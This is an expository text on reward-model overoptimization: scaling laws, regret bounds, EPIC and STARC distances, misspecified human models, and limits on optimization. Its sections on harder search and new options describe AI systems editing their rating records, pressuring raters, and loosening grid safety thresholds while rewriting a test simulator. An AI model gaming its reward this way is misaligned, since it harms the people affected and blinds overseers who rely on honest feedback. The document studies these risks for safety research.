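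Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

This is because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above average. To test the formula, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and much smaller reward models were trained on them. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak quality. With noisy labels, it explained about 95%, although $\ln M$ without the square root fit slightly better for the smallest reward model.

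Collecting more ratings therefore improves safety under stronger optimization only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. If a company collects ten times as many comparisons, its data support about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

These curves all measure the gap between the recorded label, as the reward model extends it, and the rater's judgment. If a rater falls for false citations, a model standing in for that rater will also score them highly, and they will appear on the curve as higher quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people intend. A 2022 experiment that Lambert describes leaves it out too. In that experiment, Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half, optimized a language model against a reward model trained on one half, and tested it with a reward model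 trained on the other. After about 150,000 samples, improvement on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. But the same kinds of rater had labelled both halves, so the test couldn't detect mistakes that the raters shared.

### Predicting regret before training

A reward model with low average error on test data can still cause a great deal of regret. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the average size of the error on the drafts a language model normally writes. Choosing the best of $n$ makes any particular draft at most $n$ times as likely as before, so the average error on chosen drafts is at most $n\varepsilon$. Compared with choosing by true value from the same drafts,

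$$\text{regret} \le 2n\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.04 for the better of two drafts, but only below 20 for the best of 1,000. The second guarantee is nearly useless because a small average error can include large errors on rare drafts. Suppose the reward model overrates one draft in 1,000 by 10 points and scores the rest perfectly. Its average error is 0.01, yet a batch of 1,000 drafts has a 63% chance of containing an overrated one, which will almost always be chosen. Reinforcement learning has no fixed $n$ that limits how strongly it optimizes.

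A better measure would compare the reward functions themselves. This takes care, because two reward functions can look very different and still rank every policy in the same order. For example, one might be twice the other, or they might differ by *potential shaping*, which adds reward when an agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. For a model that answers single prompts, shaping adds the same number to the score of every answer to a given prompt.

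The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes the effect of shaping and then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of rewards:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. It puts an upper limit on the regret of optimal policies, but Skalse and colleagues showed that this limit depends on how large the rewards are rather than on how much policies can differ in what they achieve. When rewards are large but policies differ little, the limit can be too high to rule out an agent losing everything at stake.

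Their own STARC distances put each reward function into a standard form $c(R)$, scale it to size 1, and measure how far apart the results are:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

One choice of $c$ replaces each action's reward with how much better or worse the action is than what a fixed policy would usually do. Skalse and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of $d$. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

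A developer needs both reward functions to use either distance, and nobody can write down a reward function for informed approval. A STARC distance also applies to only one environment and leaves out any state that an agent can't reach there. A distance calculated for a model that only writes summaries therefore doesn't cover what the model would do with access to the file of ratings, and it no longer guarantees anything if the model gains that access.

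### Wrong assumptions about the rater

Developers could try to infer what raters value and train a model on that instead. The inference requires a *human model*, an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) showed that a small error in the human model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values.

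Their worst cases use biases designed to do damage, but a simple oversight can have a similar effect. Suppose a rater answers at random 2% of the time and otherwise always rejects an answer that could poison someone. The rater picks the safe answer in 99% of comparisons. A developer who forgets to account for the random answers and applies the Bradley–Terry formula will infer that the poisonous answer is 4.6 points worse, since $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. The true difference could be 20 points, or 2,000. If it is 20, a model that relied on the inferred value would accept a 10% risk of poisoning someone for a 90% chance of gaining one point. The calculated average gain would be 0.44 points, but the true average would be a loss of 1.1 points.

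Hong and Bhatia consider their more hopeful result the more important one. It shows that, under assumptions they find reasonable, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model of how people choose. Research on how people choose should therefore steadily make the inferred values more accurate.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurts inference much more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who can't see far ahead walks to a small reward nearby and misses a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the small reward is almost as good as the large one. It wouldn't conclude this if it knew that the person was short-sighted.

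These errors affect attempts to infer informed approval, or any target beyond it, from ratings, including the method of correcting for a rater's beliefs. They don't affect a model that only predicts what raters will say. Training toward a better target can therefore remove one source of error but add another.

### Harder search and new options

A gap between targets can widen because a model searches harder among familiar options, for example by writing 10,000 summaries instead of ten. It can also widen because the model gains new options, such as editing its ratings or threatening the people who give them, which can achieve things that no number of summaries could.

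| Neighbouring targets | Effect of harder search | Effect of new options |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label and rater's judgment | Finds text that the reward model overrates, until new ratings correct it | Widens from almost nothing to the whole range of value if the model can write to the record |
| Rater's judgment and informed approval | Finds the mistakes that raters can't catch, which new ratings don't correct | Widens greatly if the model can pressure raters or control what they see |
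| Informed approval and reflective approval | Small effect on narrow tasks | Raises questions that nobody has thought through, such as whether to replace people with emulations |
| Reflective approval and human values | No effect if they are the same thing | No effect if they are the same thing; otherwise unknown |

Harder search probably widens the gap between the rater's judgment and informed approval more than new options do, because it finds errors that another round of ratings would not correct. New options have the larger effect on the gap between the recorded label and the rater's judgment. A company could test a model for years without seeing those two disagree, then see them disagree as much as possible on the day it gives the model one new permission.

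*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses the problem of new options mathematically. In its model, a designer fixes a reward for outcomes before anyone knows which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about. The AI then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. The paper calls the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what a policy chosen without any knowledge would achieve. Random behaviour is therefore safe in this model, and causing a catastrophe requires competence.

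One example is an AI that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A modestly capable system might improve maintenance, while a very capable one might loosen the thresholds and rewrite the simulator. Those changes would earn more reward but risk a catastrophic blackout.

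The designer could rule out these two tricks, but would also have to rule out every other trick in advance. The main theorem is that the information needed for a safe reward function is at least the product of two quantities: roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome, and the number of safe outcomes on the list. The list needs many outcomes because most of them will turn out to be impossible. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. Tyre's trillion labels, at one bit each, would come to 125 gigabytes.

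That comparison is unfair to Tyre, because the theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value as a group, but learning one group's value still reveals nothing about the other groups. Tyre was counting on the AI to generalize, and a language model starts with concepts that connect very different situations. So the theorem is a good reason to doubt that anyone could specify safe outcomes from scratch, but it is much weaker evidence about how many ratings it would take to pick out a concept that a model already has.

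### What would keep the gaps small

The most direct remedy is to search through fewer drafts. Suppose that the drafts' true value is normally distributed with variance 1, and that raters judge most drafts perfectly. But one draft in 10,000 contains a harmful error that raters like so much that they always choose that draft, and acting on it loses 20 points.

| Drafts to choose from | Average value to the user | Average value if people can undo 90% of the harm |
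|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | −11.2 | 0.15 |

If there is no way to undo the harm, choosing from 100 drafts is better than choosing from ten and far better than choosing from 10,000. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some reward function combined with some limit on optimization does better than a policy chosen without any knowledge, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem doesn't specify the limit. To find it in this example, a company would need to know how often raters make the disastrous mistake, but raters can't report a mistake they don't notice.

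KL penalties are a common way to limit search, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments a penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It may offer no protection against heavy-tailed errors. Capping the score would remove the heavy tail, but could create a new error where real stakes are very large. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one, because the cap gives them similar scores.

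Continued feedback also helps. If a company splits training into $k$ rounds and fits a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$, assuming each round behaves like the first. Marklund and colleagues add that people can respond to what an AI does, and that the AI can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Such feedback should keep the recorded label close to the rater's judgment. It will bring the rater's judgment closer to informed approval only if it contains information that the first rating lacked, such as a complaint from the clinic that used the wrong dose.

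People often learn those facts after someone has acted on the answer, so it matters whether they can undo the result. The table's last column assumes they can reverse nine-tenths of the harm, which raises the best number of drafts among those shown from 100 to 1,000. A wrong dose may be harder to undo than a wrong summary, which is easy to withdraw. Someone must also notice the harm and still be able to act. If a model has altered its raters' opinions or their records, it may have removed both the evidence of a mistake and the wish to correct it.
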